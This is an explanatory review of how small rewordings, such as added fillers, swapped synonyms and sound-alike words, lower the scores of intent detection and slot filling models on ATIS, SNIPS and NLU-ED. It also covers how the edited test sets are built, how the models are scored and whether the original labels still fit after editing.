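# How Small Changes of Wording Affect Intent Detection and Slot Filling Models

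## What do intent and slot models do, and how are they scored?

Intent detection and slot filling are natural language processing tasks that turn a request in ordinary words into a form a program can act on. Intent detection identifies the action the user wants, such as playing music or finding a flight. Slot filling picks out the details the action needs, such as the artist or the destination. In a voice assistant, speech recognition software first turns sound into text, an intent and slot model labels the text, and other software carries out the action. Chatbots skip the speech recognition step.

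Since 2019 the best models have labelled more than 95% of intents and slots correctly on the two standard English tests, ATIS and SNIPS, but these scores are fragile. In *NATURE*, a paper unrelated to the journal, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021) added a short closing phrase such as "if you can" to every test request. This halved the share of requests that a leading model got entirely right, averaged over three datasets. Understanding how a polite phrase could have this effect requires knowing how the models label a request, what the tests contain and how researchers score the results.

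### Labelling a request word by word

An utterance is one request by a user, as text. "Book a flight from San Jose to NYC" is an example from Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*. The utterance as a whole gets one label, its intent, which here is a request for flights. Every word also gets a tag:

| book | a | flight | from | San | Jose | to | NYC |
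|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | B-departure city | I-departure city | O | B-arrival city |

B marks the first word of a detail, I marks each later word in it, and O marks a word outside any detail. The type of detail (departure city) is the slot, and the words that supply it ("San Jose") are the slot value. When a user names two artists in a row, the B tag shows where the second name begins.

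A music request from the same paper works the same way. Its intent is PlayMusic:

| Play | a | song | by | Bob | Dylan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | B-artist | I-artist |

The words that are not slot values make up the carrier phrase, such as "book a flight from … to …" or "play a song by …". Although these words are tagged O, they help determine both the slots and the intent. In "book a flight from San Jose", only the word "from" shows that San Jose is the place of departure, and "flight" indicates the intent, as "play" does in a music request. A user can also reword the carrier phrase in dozens of ways without changing the request.

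Most experiments on rewording use ATIS and SNIPS, which give each utterance a single intent label. This is a simplification. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites an internal Amazon dataset in which about 52% of utterances contain several intents.

### Three joint models

Separate models can handle the two tasks, but the result of each helps predict the other. Qin, Che and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Stack-Propagation Framework with Token-Level Intent Detection for Spoken Language Understanding* that a request to watch a movie is more likely to contain a movie's name than a song's. A joint model therefore predicts the intent and the slots together.

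A typical model uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. A classifier takes the encoder's output and computes a probability for every possible intent, and the model outputs the most probable one. A second classifier chooses a tag for each word in the same way. During training, an algorithm compares both sets of predictions with human labels and adjusts the network to reduce the errors, so errors on either task change the shared encoder.

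Chen, Zhuo and Wang (2019), in *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, built the plainest version, which others call JointBERT. Its encoder is BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on books and Wikipedia, largely by hiding words and having the network fill them in. BERT places a special marker before the first word, and JointBERT predicts the intent from the vector at that marker. Because BERT splits rarer words into pieces, the tag for each word comes from the vector of its first piece. The whole prediction factorises as

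P(intent, tags | utterance) = P(intent | utterance) × P(tag 1 | utterance) × … × P(tag N | utterance).

No term in this product links a tag to the previous tag or to the intent, so any coordination among them has to come from the encoder. The encoder seems to be enough on clean text, since results barely changed when Chen and colleagues added a layer that scores whole sequences of tags. Joint training helped a little, raising slot F1 on SNIPS (a score for slots, defined below) to 97.0, from 95.8 when the tasks were trained separately.

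"BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling" also describes a case where earlier training on Wikipedia probably helped. An older model without BERT labeled the film title "Mother Joan of the Angels" as some other kind of object and classified the request as a restaurant booking. JointBERT got both the title and the intent right, and the film has a Wikipedia entry.

Qin and colleagues explicitly linked the two tasks in a model called Stack-Propagation. It predicts an intent at every word, feeds those intent probabilities into the component that chooses the slot tags, and decides the intent of the whole utterance by a vote among the words. This design is meant to limit the damage from errors, since if the intent is wrong at two words, the slot component still has correct intent information at the others. In Qin and colleagues' equations, information flows from intent to slots, although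 Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues describe it as flowing the other way. To measure how much intent helps with slots, Qin and colleagues replaced the predicted intent with the true one. Slot F1 rose from 94.2 to 96.1 on SNIPS but only from 95.9 to 96.0 on ATIS. Those figures are for a version with its own small encoder; the version relevant to the rewording experiments uses BERT instead.

*A Bi-model based RNN Semantic Frame Parsing Model for Intent Detection* (Wang, Shen and Jin, 2018) describes the Bi-Model, which predates both. It uses LSTMs, recurrent networks that process an utterance one word at a time and carry a running state. One network, a pair of LSTMs that read the utterance forwards and backwards, predicts the intent, and a second such network predicts the slots. At each word, each network receives the other's state as well as its own. Each training batch first updates the intent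 network using the intent errors, then updates the slot network using the slot errors. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues call the Bi-Model "Bi-RNN" in their experiments.

The Bi-Model's word vectors start out random, so it learns English only from a few thousand labelled requests. If a request is reworded with a synonym that never occurs in them, the model has no information about that word. The two BERT designs start from a model already trained on text that contains most common words many times, in many contexts.

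### The datasets

| | Training utterances | Tuning utterances | Test utterances | Intents | Distinct words in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 4,478 | 500 | 893 | 21 | 867 |
| SNIPS | 13,084 | 700 | 700 | 7 | 11,418 |
| NLU-ED | 20,628 | 2,544 | 2,544 | 64 | 7,010 |

ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, dates from 1990 and consists of transcripts of people asking aloud about flights, fares and airports. According to *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the first release held 740 usable questions, each with a recording, a transcript and the database query that answers it, and the version in use today combines later releases. Weld and colleagues report that 75% of ATIS samples share a single intent, the request for flights. A program that always answered "flight" would therefore be right about 75% of the time, and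 a reported intent accuracy of 97% should be judged against that baseline. Critics have also faulted the dataset for labelling errors, and its wording is narrow. Sengupta and colleagues counted 430 different words in the carrier phrases of ATIS against 842 in those of SNIPS, although ATIS utterances are longer (11.3 words on average against 9.1).

The SNIPS dataset comes from Snips, a company whose voice assistant ran on the user's own device. The company had promised not to collect its customers' queries, so it paid for invented ones. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes more than 16,000 crowdsourced queries, spread about equally over seven intents: playing music, adding a song to a playlist, booking a restaurant, asking about the weather, rating a book, searching for a creative work and looking up film showtimes. Song, book and film titles account for much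 of the large vocabulary, and they make slot boundaries hard to find because almost any string of words can be a title.

*Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (Liu, Eshghi and colleagues, 2019) presents NLU-ED, a dataset of requests to a home robot. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace were asked, for example, how they would tell a digital assistant to schedule a meeting, and typed replies like "Schedule a chat with Adam on Thursday afternoon". The dataset has 25,716 utterances with 64 intents, though Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues count 69. It is messier than the other two datasets. The three students who marked the slots reached only moderate agreement with one another, and some requests are ambiguous. In "play space invaders please", for example, the title could be a song or a game.

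Recent work on large language models favours the MASSIVE dataset, which Amazon released in 2022. Professional translators had adapted an existing English collection of assistant requests into about fifty other languages. MASSIVE has 60 intents in 18 domains, according to *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026).

Much of this text is tidier than speech. Crowd workers typed their sentences, and Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues note that makers of such benchmarks deliberately remove fillers like "you know".

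### Three scores and one wrong boundary

Intent accuracy is the share of utterances whose predicted intent matches the label. A few ATIS utterances have a compound label of two intents, and Weld and colleagues report that some research groups accept either intent as correct while others require both.

Slot F1 compares whole slot values. A predicted slot counts as correct only if its type and both its boundaries match the human label. Precision is the number of correct slots divided by the number the model predicted, recall is the number of correct slots divided by the number that are really there, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

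F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Most papers pool the slots of the entire test set before dividing.

Frame accuracy is the share of utterances for which the model gets the intent and every slot right. Papers also call it end-to-end, overall or semantic accuracy. It is a strict measure, but arguably the right one for an assistant, because a booking with the wrong departure city is wrong even if the date is correct.

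Suppose a user says "book a flight from San Jose to NYC on Friday". This request has three slots: departure city, arrival city and day. The model gets the intent right and tags nine of the ten words correctly, but it marks "Jose" as outside, so the departure city comes out as "San". The model predicts three slots and gets two right, so precision, recall and slot F1 are all 2/3, and frame accuracy is 0.

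Predicting a slot with the wrong boundary lowers the score more than missing the slot altogether, because the error counts both as a predicted slot that does not exist and as a real slot that the model missed.

| Error in an utterance with three slots | Precision | Recall | Slot F1 | Frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot with a wrong boundary | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One slot missed | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 0 |
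| One extra slot invented | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 | 0 |

Over a whole test set, the relation between the two scores depends on how the errors spread. Suppose every utterance has k slots, every intent is right and every slot error is a wrong boundary or a wrong type, so that precision, recall and F1 coincide. If the errors pile up in a few hopeless utterances, frame accuracy equals slot F1. If they fall one to an utterance, then

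frame accuracy = 1 − k × (1 − F1),

down to a floor of zero. With three slots, an F1 of 95% then goes with a frame accuracy of 85%, and an F1 of 85% with a frame accuracy of 55%. Ten points of F1 have cost thirty points of frame accuracy. Errors that strike each slot independently land in between, at F1 to the power k: about 86% and 61% in the same two cases.

If an edit makes the model misplace one slot boundary in every utterance, frame accuracy falls to zero, while slot F1 still looks fairly good and intent accuracy may not change.

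### Scores on the original tests

The table gives intent accuracy, slot F1 and frame accuracy, in that order, on the unedited test sets.

| Model | Who ran it | ATIS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JointBERT | Chen and colleagues | 97.5 / 96.1 / 88.2 | 98.6 / 97.0 / 92.8 |
| Stack-Propagation with BERT | Qin and colleagues | 97.5 / 96.1 / 88.6 | 99.0 / 97.0 / 92.9 |
| Stack-Propagation with BERT | Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues | 96.5 / 95.7 / 86.2 | 98.3 / 95.0 / 87.9 |
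| Bi-Model | Qin and colleagues | 96.4 / 95.5 / 85.7 | 97.2 / 93.5 / 83.8 |
| Bi-Model | Weld and colleagues | 96.1 / 95.1 / 84.9 | 96.7 / 88.5 / 75.4 |
| Bi-Model | Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues | 97.6 / 94.9 / 84.7 | 97.1 / 89.4 / 76.6 |

Even on unedited requests, the best of these models makes at least one error in about one ATIS request in nine. In Qin and colleagues' runs on SNIPS, the Bi-Model scores 3.5 points lower than the BERT model on slot F1 but 9.1 points lower on frame accuracy.

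The three runs of the Bi-Model on SNIPS differ by more than eight points in frame accuracy, although the design and the test set are the same. Training length and other settings vary between groups. Wang and colleagues' own ATIS scores are even higher (99.0 for intent, 96.9 for slots), but they trained on all 4,978 utterances and held none back for tuning. A drop after rewording is therefore only meaningful relative to the clean score from the same run, because comparing one group's score on edited text with another group's clean score can create or hide a drop of several points.

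These models still make many errors on NLU-ED, where Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues got a frame accuracy of 67.8% with Stack-Propagation and 61.7% with the Bi-Model. ATIS and SNIPS, by contrast, had little room left for improvement by 2019. In *Bi-directional Joint Neural Networks for Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Han, Long and colleagues (2022) reported frame accuracies of 88.6% on ATIS and 92.8% on SNIPS for a more elaborate BERT design, about what the field had reached in 2019. Ganesh and colleagues now consider SNIPS too easy to tell current language models apart.

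All these figures share a limitation that a better model would not remove. In each dataset, the test utterances were collected together with the training utterances, so habits of phrasing in one are likely to appear in the other. The Snips company's own software shows how far matching phrasing alone can go. Its first stage stores each training request as a template, so "set the kitchen lights to blue" becomes a fixed string with a list of rooms in one gap and a list of colours in the other. Coucke and colleagues guarantee that this stage gets a perfect F1 on the training requests, though it only matches templates. They added a second, statistical stage because the templates fail on any wording they do not already contain. Neural models go well beyond templates, but a test from the same source as the training data cannot show how far. A score of 97% on such a test could mean that a model recognises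 what people want, or only how one group of contributors asked for it.

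## How are the edited test requests made, and do they keep their labels?

Researchers try to separate these two explanations by changing the wording of a test request without changing its meaning. A model that has learned what people want should give the same answer to both versions. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this an invariance test. It is one part of CheckList, their method for testing language software, which they modelled on how engineers test ordinary programs. The tester edits inputs in ways that should not affect their labels and runs the model on both versions. The failure rate is the share of answers that change.

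Ribeiro and colleagues' first examples come from sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the result. When they swapped place names in late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service changed its answer 20.8% of the time. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed 10.2% of its answers. The test needs no labelled tweets, because it only compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

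The drawback is that a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer before and after the edit. A program that always answers "flight" would have a failure rate of zero on the intents of ATIS, whatever the edit. Intent and slot researchers therefore usually copy the human labels from the original requests to the edited ones, score the model's answers to the edited requests against those labels, and compare the result with its score on the original requests. With either procedure, the result means little unless the edit leaves the correct label unchanged.

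### A tag for every word

Copying the intent label is trivial. Slots are harder because every word of the edited request needs a tag.

Replacing one word with another leaves the slot tags unchanged. "Reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC" has the same tags in the same places as "book a flight from San Jose to NYC". Added words can be tagged O unless they fall inside a slot value, as in "San like Jose", which can't be tagged sensibly.

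Labels are hardest to keep when a request is reworded. If "tell me the weather this week" becomes "whats the weather forecast for this week", the date moves from the fifth and sixth words to the sixth and seventh, and someone has to find it again. If the new version had "over the next few days" instead, a program looking for "this week" would find nothing. Speech recognition causes the same problem, since the recogniser may return more or fewer words than the user spoke. The LAUG toolkit does put requests through a speech recogniser, but Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues ruled out simulated recognition errors for this reason. They also rejected swapping slot values for others of the same type, because that requires a good dictionary of values for every new dataset.

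### The NATURE operators

NATURE has ten operators that make very small edits to a request. They add a filler, replace a word with a supposed synonym, or replace a word with one that sounds similar. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues illustrate all ten on a request from SNIPS, "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist". Here "tune" is labeled as a music item, and "sxsw", short for the South by Southwest festival, is part of the playlist's name.

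| Operator | Edited request |
|---|---|
| Filler at the start | okay so add tune to sxsw fresh playlist |
| Filler before the verb | like add tune to sxsw fresh playlist |
| Filler after the verb | add tune actually to sxsw fresh playlist |
| Filler at the end | add tune to sxsw fresh playlist if you can |
| Synonym, verb | play tune to sxsw fresh playlist |
| Synonym, adjective | add tune to sxsw cool playlist |
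| Synonym, adverb | add prior to sxsw fresh playlist |
| Synonym, any of these or a noun | mix tune to sxsw fresh playlist |
| Synonym, stop word | add tune the sxsw fresh playlist |
| Speako | add tua to sxsw fresh playlist |

The filler operators insert phrases from short lists. Openers include "so", "well" and "okay so", and closers include "if you can", "right away" and "please and thank you". The two operators that place fillers around the verb use words such as "like", "actually" or "basically". They find the verb with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. If the tagger finds no verb where the operator expects one, the operator puts "like" before the first name in the request, as in "let's check like avengers". The tagger can make mistakes. In the table, the filler that should follow the verb comes after "tune", perhaps because the tagger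 took "tune" for a verb.

Fillers are common in conversation, but less common than in these test sets. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues cite a rate of about 1.6% of words for Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone calls. At that rate, only about one in seven nine-word requests would contain a filler, whereas every request in a filler test set does. A score on such a set therefore shows how much damage a filler does when it occurs, and a designer would have to weight it by how often users produce one.

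Each synonym operator replaces a verb, an adjective, an adverb, a stop word (a very common grammatical word, such as "to" or "the"), or a random choice among verbs, adjectives, adverbs and nouns. The program blanks out a word of the chosen class in the request and uses BERT to produce a ranked list of candidates to fill the blank. It then puts each candidate into the sentence, runs the tagger again, discards candidates of a different class, and takes the replacement from the rest. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues preferred BERT to a dictionary because many dictionary entries list no synonyms.

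BERT, however, ranks words by how well they fit the gap, and words that fit often mean something different from the original. For "buy" in "let me buy it", its candidates include "get" and "purchase" but also "give" and "sell". For "quickly" in "i said it quickly", they include "slow". The word-class check cannot remove "sell" because it is also a verb.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often BERT's replacements for a word are synonyms. They hid words in news articles, took BERT's thirty best guesses for each, and looked them up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. On average, the thirty guesses contained 0.08 synonyms in the sense the sentence required, 0.36 synonyms in some other sense and 0.06 antonyms. Almost 29 had no listed relation to the hidden word. WordNet misses some acceptable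 replacements, and NATURE's word-class check would remove some of the unsuitable guesses, but synonyms are so rare among the guesses that the method will still often choose a word that isn't one.

The problem is worse when a request contains no word of the class an operator targets, because the operator then replaces a noun. The example request has no adverb, so the adverb operator replaced "tune" with "prior". Nouns are often slot values, so this rule affects how to interpret the scores of the adjective and adverb operators.

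The speako operator imitates a slip of the tongue or a mishearing by replacing a random word in the request with one that sounds similar. The replacement comes from a list of words that occur at least 1,000 times in English Wikipedia, a cut-off meant to keep out nonsense and misspellings, though "tua" got through. The program converts the words to the phonetic alphabet and picks the listed word with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the original. This distance is the smallest number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one spelling into the other. "Watch" (/wɒtʃ/) and "which" (/wɪtʃ/) differ in one symbol, so "let me watch a comedy video" can become "let me which a comedy video". To show that such slips are common, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues cite a range of 48% to 67.4% of all spoken errors, but both sources for it are about children's speech, and the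 researchers found no comparable figures for people talking to machines.

### The Random and Hard sets

Each request gets one edit from one operator, so that it stays recognisable. Applying each operator separately to a whole test set gives ten edited sets, each as large as the original. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues also built two mixed sets.

For the Random set, the program picks one of the ten operators at random for each request. The scores are averages over ten draws of the set. On the SNIPS version, the frame accuracy of Stack-Propagation averaged 53.8%, with a reported spread of 3.2 points between draws, so a study that edits its test set only once can be off by that much by chance.

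For the Hard set, they applied each operator to the request and kept the version for which JointBERT gave the correct label the lowest probability. JointBERT is not one of the two models they tested, so the set contains edits that are hard for a similar model. Averaged over ATIS, SNIPS and NLU-ED, Stack-Propagation's frame accuracy was 80.6% on clean requests, 59.0% on the mixed Random set and 28.9% on the mixed Hard set.

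Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues present the Hard score as a lower bound on performance and consider that the Hard set may contain more noise than Random. The selection rule makes this likely. When an edit changes the intent of a request, a good classifier should become less confident in the old label. Picking the edit with the lowest confidence therefore selects both edits that damaged the meaning and edits that exposed a weakness in the classifier.

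In the SNIPS version, 52.3% of the edits are closing phrases such as "if you can", which hardly ever change what a person wants. In the ATIS version, about three quarters are synonym replacements, which are more likely to change the meaning, so the ATIS figure for Hard is less trustworthy than the SNIPS figure.

### Two designs from Amazon

Sengupta and colleagues use seven kinds of noise that Amazon sees in conversations between customers and chatbots: abbreviations, capitals, misspellings, changed word forms, paraphrases, punctuation and synonyms. They paid trained staff to write the abbreviations, word forms, paraphrases and synonyms for both datasets, and to punctuate ATIS, which has no punctuation. They told the staff to change only the carrier phrase, so "San Jose" and "NYC" stay as they are, but the words around them can become "reserve a flight" or "can you book me a flight". This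 solves most of the tagging problem and rules out edits like changing "tune" to "prior".

Programs made the other two kinds of edited request. One put whole requests in capitals. The other replaced 15% of words with misspellings from a public collection of people's real errors, and it could also alter slot values.

Human editing is expensive, so the hand-made sets are small. They cover about 200 requests per dataset, or about 100 for abbreviations and word forms, because the editors skipped any request they could not alter naturally. With 200 requests, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about five points. After the editing, quality checkers reviewed a quarter of each set and required at least 95% of that sample to be realistic and typical of its kind of noise.

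Since the editors worked on only a subset of the test requests, comparing their set with the full test set would mix the effect of the edits with the difficulty of the requests in the subset. Sengupta and colleagues therefore scored each edited set against a control set of the same requests in their clean form. Anyone reusing the data needs the same kind of control set. The directory listing in the public release, Amazon Science's *Real World Noise Benchmarks for Natural Language Understanding*, shows one file of edited requests per kind of noise and no control files, so the clean requests would have to come from the original datasets.

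A later Amazon team returned to automatic editing on a larger scale. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) edited ATIS, SNIPS and the English part of MASSIVE in three ways. They replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, replaced words with others that sound alike according to a pronouncing dictionary (edits called oronyms), and used a language model trained for the purpose to write paraphrases. The two word-swapping methods changed at most three words per request and did not change key words derived from the names of the domains, intents and slots.

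Qiang and colleagues copied the original tags wherever an edit had not changed the number or order of words. For paraphrases, a program derived new tags from the annotations of the original request. Finally, they discarded every edited request whose BERTScore against the original was below 0.85. BERTScore compares two texts by matching each word's BERT vector with the most similar vector in the other text, and it is close to 1 when the texts are nearly identical.

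Both the synonym source and the filter have known weaknesses. WordNet lists synonyms for each sense of a word, and a program that ignores the sense will pick wrong ones. In a film review, for example, "commend" can replace "recommend", but "urge", which WordNet also lists, cannot. Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of 26,600 replacements made by a well-known attack program that uses WordNet matched the sense of the original word. That program searches for replacements that mislead a classifier, so Qiang and colleagues' random choice of synonyms probably does better, but their examples include "email to novel contact" for "email to new contact".

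A similarity threshold catches few such errors, because most of the request has not changed. Chiang and Lee used sentence encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector, to compare edited news passages with the originals. Passages with antonyms swapped in scored about as high as those with synonyms, and those with random common words still scored roughly 0.80 or more. Attack programs often use thresholds of around 0.85 or lower. BERTScore compares texts word by word and may be somewhat more sensitive, but it has the same difficulty with a short request in which seven of eight words are unchanged.

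### Drops in points and relative drops

A drop in points is the clean score minus the perturbed score. Qiang and colleagues report a relative drop instead, under the name performance drop rate:

relative drop = 1 − perturbed score / clean score.

On MASSIVE, sound-alike words lowered JointBERT's intent accuracy from 90.19% to 70.77%, a drop of 19.42 points, or 21.5% in relative terms (1 − 70.77/90.19). Each edited request has exactly one clean partner, so both scores cover the same requests. JointBERT's clean accuracy therefore varies a little with the type of edit (90.19% for the partners of the sound-alike edits, 89.30% for those of the paraphrases).

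Absolute and relative drops in score can rank models in opposite orders. After synonym edits, JointBERT's slot F1 on MASSIVE fell from 80.83 to 74.77, a drop of 6.1 points, or 7.5%. The slot F1 of GPT-3.5, a large language model given only ten worked examples, fell from 34.43 to 31.57, a drop of 2.9 points, or 8.3%. GPT-3.5 looks twice as robust in points but slightly less robust in percentage terms, because its original score was much lower.

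Papers do not always make clear whether they report a drop in percentage points or as a relative percentage. When Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues write that the closing filler lowers frame accuracy by about 40%, they mean points. Stack-Propagation's average, for example, fell from 80.6% to 40.3%, a drop of 40.3 points but a relative drop of half. Ganesh and colleagues state that their figures are points, so comparing them with Qiang and colleagues' percentages requires converting one into the other.

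For the language model LLaMA-7b on paraphrased MASSIVE requests, Qiang and colleagues report a clean intent accuracy of 82.78%, a perturbed accuracy of 80.21% and a relative drop of 8.62%. Those two accuracies give a relative drop of only 3.1%. A clean accuracy of 87.78% would give 8.62%, so 82.78% is probably a typo.

Both measures hide some of the instability that an invariance test would find, because some answers change from wrong to right:

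drop in points = share of requests that went from right to wrong − share that went from wrong to right.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a toolkit from IBM for making such edits. On a set of multiple-choice questions, swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" left every model's accuracy nearly unchanged, yet changed about fifty of each model's answers. Average accuracy can therefore stay stable even when a user's request that used to work fails after a slight change of wording.

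### Do the labels still fit?

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues tested their assumption with human raters. They drew 120 edited requests, 40 from each dataset and 12 from each operator, and added 12 high-quality unedited requests as controls. Fourteen researchers in language processing and machine learning, none involved in the project, volunteered. Each of two groups of seven received 60 edited requests and the 12 controls, and marked their intent and slot labels as reasonable or unreasonable.

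| Labels judged reasonable | Group 1, edited | Group 1, controls | Group 2, edited | Group 2, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 89.0% | 97.6% | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Slots | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The slot labels were correct almost as often in the edited requests as in the controls. This makes sense because a slot tag records only the type of detail. If "sxsw fresh" becomes "sxsw cool", the user is asking for a different playlist, but the words still name a playlist, so the tags are still correct.

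Intent labels did worse. The raters rejected about one in eight on the edited requests, against one in forty on the controls. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues attribute part of this to operators that change verbs, which often determine the intent. The average probably understates the effect of those operators, because 48 of the 120 edited requests in the survey had fillers added. If raters accepted the intent labels of the filler requests as often as those of the controls, they accepted only about 81% of the intent labels on the synonym and speako requests. Twelve requests per operator are too few to tell which operator is responsible. The controls were also hand-picked, so a random sample of unedited requests might have scored lower and made the gap smaller.

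The verb edit in the table above shows what the raters objected to. It changed "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" to "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist", but the required intent was still to add a song to a playlist. The edited sentence is a little odd, but anyone who had to choose would probably say that the user wants to hear music. In CheckList's terms, this edit belongs in a directional expectation test, where the tester expects the answer to change in a known way.

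Qiang and colleagues give a similar case as an example of failure. The original request, "create an alarm for today at ten am", had the intent of setting an alarm, and its paraphrase was "set a reminder for today at ten am". The model classified the paraphrase as setting a calendar entry, which counted as an error. After further training on edited requests, it classified the paraphrase as setting an alarm, which counted as a repair. But a person who asks for a reminder may well want a calendar entry, so the model was arguably right before the training and wrong after it. The pair's BERTScore was above 0.85, as expected when five of the eight words are identical and the other three have close counterparts. "Alarm" is also the name of a domain in MASSIVE, so the protected list should have stopped the word-swapping methods from changing it, but the paraphrasing model evidently wasn't restricted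 in this way.

Errors of this sort can make a measured drop too large or too small. Suppose an edit changes the real intent of ten requests in a test of 100, but their labels stay the same. A model that identifies every intent correctly will lose ten points of accuracy, which readers will mistake for brittleness. A model that ignores the verb and relies on the word "playlist" will keep its old answers and lose nothing.

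The survey can be roughly compared with the Random set because both have the same mix of operators and datasets, with each operator equally likely and the three datasets weighted equally in the averages. Raters accepted about ten points fewer intent labels on edited requests than on controls. On the Random set, Stack-Propagation's intent accuracy fell by 4.2 points (from 93.3% to 89.1%) and the Bi-Model's by 5.5. Label errors could therefore account for the whole drop. They may not, because the models must also have given the original intent to many requests for which the raters found it unreasonable, and those answers counted as correct. The intent scores on this mixture don't show much, because the drops are too small relative to the labelling problem.

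Stack-Propagation's frame accuracy fell by 21.6 points, more than twice what doubtful intent labels could explain, and the raters found little extra wrong with the slots, so most of that fall is probably real. The falls on the sets that contain only fillers are even more likely to be real, because the meaning there is rarely in dispute. A possible exception is closers like "right now", which a user asking about the weather might well mean as a time.

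After a sound-alike edit, a request's label can still match what the speaker meant even though the text no longer expresses it. "Give mi moore lite", one of Qiang and colleagues' examples, keeps the label for making the lights brighter because that is what the imagined speaker asked for, but the model classified "mi moore" as a person's name. The label is a valid target for a voice assistant because it records what the user wanted, but people reading only the text might not be able to recover it. A fair test of a model would therefore include a human score on the same garbled requests.

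### Measuring whether meaning survives

Surveys with human raters take time, and researchers have begun to use large language models for part of the work. A recent example is Tran's toolkit, which offers 68 kinds of edit in eleven families, from typing errors and dropped stop words to changes of layout, and applies one at a time. For most edits, the same input and settings always produce the same output. The toolkit is meant to give edits fixed definitions, because two studies that both report results for "typos" may have made quite different changes. Its synonym edit chooses words by their sense in context, which is the first remedy Chiang and Lee recommend.

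Tran measures preservation of meaning with two numbers. The first is how often a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judges that the original and edited texts mean the same, with three judgments for each of 313 pairs. The second is an edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed, because a judgment of "same" is uninformative when the two texts are almost identical. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every case for edits to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation marks, and in 74% of cases for edits to words. The average was 67% over all edits that the toolkit classes as harmless surface changes, and 15% over a control group of edits that were meant to change the content.

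The 74% for word edits is close to the estimated 81% for NATURE's word replacements, but the agreement may be accidental. Tran's figures come from six short test inputs, and Tran describes them as a demonstration of the method. The judge also mistakenly accepted a rewriting of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which cannot be the same question.

Other recent checks give higher or lower figures depending on what the raters had to decide. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit as harmless if the correct answer to the question is still the same and the text still contains what a reader needs to find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 exam questions, edited in the four ways most likely to do damage, and found five failures, a preservation rate of 99.8%. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.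 Since GPT-5 almost never reported a problem, most of the disagreements were presumably cases in which the experts saw one.

Human raters in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) rated prompts with typing errors much less favorably. They judged that both the meaning and the key information had survived in 88 of 96 prompts at the lowest error rate and 68 of 96 at the highest.

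Romanou and colleagues' criterion is the closest to what intent and slot testing needs, because it concerns the label and ignores changes in meaning that do not affect it. However, an exam question usually has several sentences or a list of possible answers to help a reader past a damaged word, while a voice assistant request such as "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" depends on its verb. None of these newer checks covers slots either. Tran's toolkit returns only the edited text, so a researcher who used it on ATIS or SNIPS would still have to work out each word's tag.

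## Why do a few extra words break slot filling?

Averaged over the three datasets, a filler at the end of the request did more damage than any synonym operator. This is surprising because a filler leaves the original words unchanged, so it should be the easiest NATURE edit for a model to handle. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues had expected the synonym operators to do the most harm. The table shows frame accuracy, in percent, after they added one filler to every test request.

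| Filler | Stack-Propagation: ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED | Bi-Model: ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 84.7 | 76.6 | 61.7 |
| Before the verb | 85.6 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| At the start | 85.8 | 54.9 | 63.9 | 82.6 | 38.4 | 59.6 |
| After the verb | 80.3 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 80.3 | 37.4 | 56.6 |
| At the end | 54.1 | 13.1 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 5.9 | 42.0 |

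A filler at the end of a request lowers Stack-Propagation's score by 32 points on ATIS, 14 on NLU-ED and 75 on SNIPS, where the share of requests it gets entirely right falls from about seven in eight to about one in eight. The average drop is 40 points, but it varies widely between datasets. Fillers elsewhere in the request do less damage. A filler before the verb lowers the score by less than a point on ATIS and about nine on SNIPS. A filler at the start is harmless on ATIS but lowers the score on SNIPS by 33 points.

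Almost all of the damage on ATIS and SNIPS is to slot filling. When filler is added to the end of an utterance, Stack-Propagation's intent accuracy slips from 96.5% to 96.3% on ATIS and from 98.3% to 97.7% on SNIPS, while its slot F1 falls from 95.7 to 88.9 on ATIS and from 95.0 to 72.1 on SNIPS. The running text of the NATURE paper swaps the intent and slot drops for ATIS, but its results table gives them correctly. Intent accuracy falls more on NLU-ED, by 7 points for Stack-Propagation and 15 for the Bi-Model.

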